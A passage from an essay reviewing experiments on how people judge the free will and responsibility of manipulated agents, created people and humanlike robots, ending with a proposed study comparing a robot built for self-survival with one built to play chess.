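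Dr. Z's influence seems to have mattered mainly because of what people thought it had done to Bill. Those who called Bill unfree tended to think that his upbringing had kept him ignorant or that killing didn't reflect who he was deep down. In Sripada's statistical model, these beliefs accounted for 82% of the difference between the two versions. Sripada then gave another 120 people the manipulation story with an extra paragraph saying that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs. White, and had core values that permitted killing her. This time 66% said that Bill acted freely.

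The extra paragraph is better evidence than the model, because Sripada varied it himself. The model shows that people's beliefs about Bill are correlated with their judgements of his freedom, but people might first decide that he is unfree and then conclude that the killing didn't reflect his real self. Björnsson's *Outsourcing the Deep Self* disputes Sripada's explanation and cites other critics who think he misused the statistical method.

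#### Which part of manipulation matters?

In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) separated a manipulator's intentions from the other things a manipulator does. They ran seven experiments, each with 480 people. In one of their six stories, a tourist on top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman want to kill someone, and he knocks over a table to kill a man called Cedric. In another version, a pigeon accidentally drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric to avoid being scalded.

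People rated the businessman's free will, responsibility, blame and causal role from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the answers. Across all six stories, the average was 3.52 when the character in the businessman's role was fully manipulated and 5.74 when something like the pigeon set off the events. The averages for free will alone were 2.64 and 5.62.

A pill from a murderous tourist differs from a nut from a pigeon in many ways, so the later experiments added the differences one at a time. Three of them had no significant effect on how people judged the second person: whether the events began with a human, whether that human acted on purpose, and whether he foresaw what the second person would do. Three other differences did affect these judgments. The table gives the second person's scores in the versions where he intended the death.

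| What the first person also did | Score without this | Score with this |
|---|---|---|
| Intended the second person's action instead of only foreseeing it | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Intended the death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Bypassed the second person's normal reasoning, for instance with a drug | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Bypassing had by far the largest effect. Murray and Lombrozo measured effects by partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation that a factor explains once we set the other factors aside. It was 0.13 for bypassing and 0.02 for intending the second person's action. Intending the death lowered the second person's score only when he intended it too, and the effect size for that interaction was also 0.02.

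Even the small effects of intention may have little to do with manipulation. People also tended to hold the *first* person less responsible when the second person intended the death, although the businessman couldn't have influenced what the tourist had already done. People seem to divide responsibility among everyone who wanted the result. The manipulator lowered the other person's score significantly more than the other person lowered the manipulator's only when the story included bypassing. If people can judge someone less free just because there is another person to blame, their judgement is an unreliable guide to whether that person was free.

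These results suggest people should be fairly willing to call Ernie free, since Diana doesn't bypass his reasoning. Sripada also expected that stories in which the manipulator creates the whole person would not lead people to think that person is unfree.

#### Reactions to the zygote story

Cova tested a version of the zygote story on 532 people. A goddess creates a zygote knowing for certain that it will become a man who, on his thirtieth birthday, kills his aunt for her money. In a second version, he gives his inheritance to found a homeless shelter. Cova combined their answers to questions about responsibility, praise or blame, and desert into a scale from −3 to 3. The man the goddess created averaged 1.79, and 88% of people put him on the responsible side of the midpoint.

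Cova also included a goddess who could predict the man's act with only 95% confidence, and a man conceived through ordinary sex. When the act was murder, people held the man less responsible if a goddess had created him (1.90 on average, against 2.73 for the man conceived ordinarily). Whether she was certain of the murder or only nearly certain made no significant difference, so determinism doesn't seem to explain the reduction. When the act was founding a shelter, the man's origin made no significant difference to how responsible people held him.

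Mele had predicted that the choice of act might affect people's reactions. Cova's explanation is that people tend to think others are good deep down, so they find it easier to believe that a good act came from the man's real self. But people's ratings of the man's *free will* fell by similar amounts for the murder and the shelter. Whether the act is good or bad may therefore affect judgements of responsibility more than judgements of freedom.

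A second study, with 1,111 people, used a less dramatic act. The man finds a wallet containing $500 and either keeps the money or returns it. In the version closest to Mele's, 78% held him responsible. This time his overall responsibility score didn't differ significantly between the versions where the goddess created him and those where she only predicted his act. Cova then asked 255 more people about a man in a world with no goddess. They held him slightly more responsible for keeping the money than the man the goddess had created (1.25 against 0.85), but the scores for returning it again didn't differ significantly.

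These studies undermine the claim that Ernie's lack of responsibility is intuitively obvious. They are a weaker test of whether a designer's *intention* matters, because the goddess in Cova's story knows what the man will do but isn't described as creating him to make him do it. Mele's Diana has that motive, and Murray and Lombrozo found that intending someone's action has an effect that merely foreseeing it doesn't.

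Mele doubts that untrained people's reactions to complicated theoretical cases matter much. He would rather consult people who have thought hard about free will and haven't made up their minds. Cova replies that responsibility comes from ordinary attitudes and practices and isn't a technical idea that belongs to philosophers. Cova is right that a theory of responsibility has to be checked against those practices. But 88% of people could still be wrong about Ernie, for example if they were so eager to condemn the murder that they paid too little attention to the goddess.

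#### Robots with and without feelings

*When Do Robots Have Free Will?* (Nahmias, Allen and Loveall, 2020) reports two experiments on people's reactions to imaginary robots that look, talk and act just like humans. In the first, 324 students read about robots that learn from experience, robots whose makers had programmed in everything they needed to know, or humans who behaved in the same ways. The students attributed much less free will to the robots than to the humans, and the reported statistics imply a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. But it made no discernible difference whether the robots had learned or come with all their knowledge built in.

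In the second experiment, 278 students read about robots that either felt pain and emotions or only appeared to. Those who read about robots with feelings attributed more free will to them, but only by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale, and they didn't hold the robots significantly more responsible. The students' beliefs about the robots' emotions accounted for the difference in free will ratings, while their beliefs about sensations such as smell did not. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that people connect free will with emotion because nothing can really matter to a being that feels nothing. This is close to John Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn.

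The humans also had living bodies, and the students probably assumed they were conscious, so the large gap between robots and humans doesn't show that people care about the source of a goal. We also can't be sure from the students' answers how people would judge current AI systems, because the students were imagining machines that nobody could tell from a person without looking inside, and they answered before talking to a language model had become an everyday experience.

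None of these experiments compares a goal of survival with a goal of winning at chess. Cova's comes closest, but it varies whether an act is good or bad. An earlier study by Joshua Shepherd, which Nahmias and his colleagues describe, similarly varies whether a robot steals a wallet or returns it. In both cases, people tended to call the robot free and responsible when told that it was conscious, but not when told that it wasn't.

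Researchers could test this directly by describing two robots with the same design and abilities, one built to keep itself running and the other to win at chess. They would have to state whether the robots feel anything, since people might otherwise credit the first robot with more freedom because they imagine that it is afraid. Nahmias and his colleagues observe that robots in films often begin to seem free when they show fear of death. Even if people still considered the first robot freer, the result would show only that they treat survival as special, and someone would still have to explain why they are right to do so.
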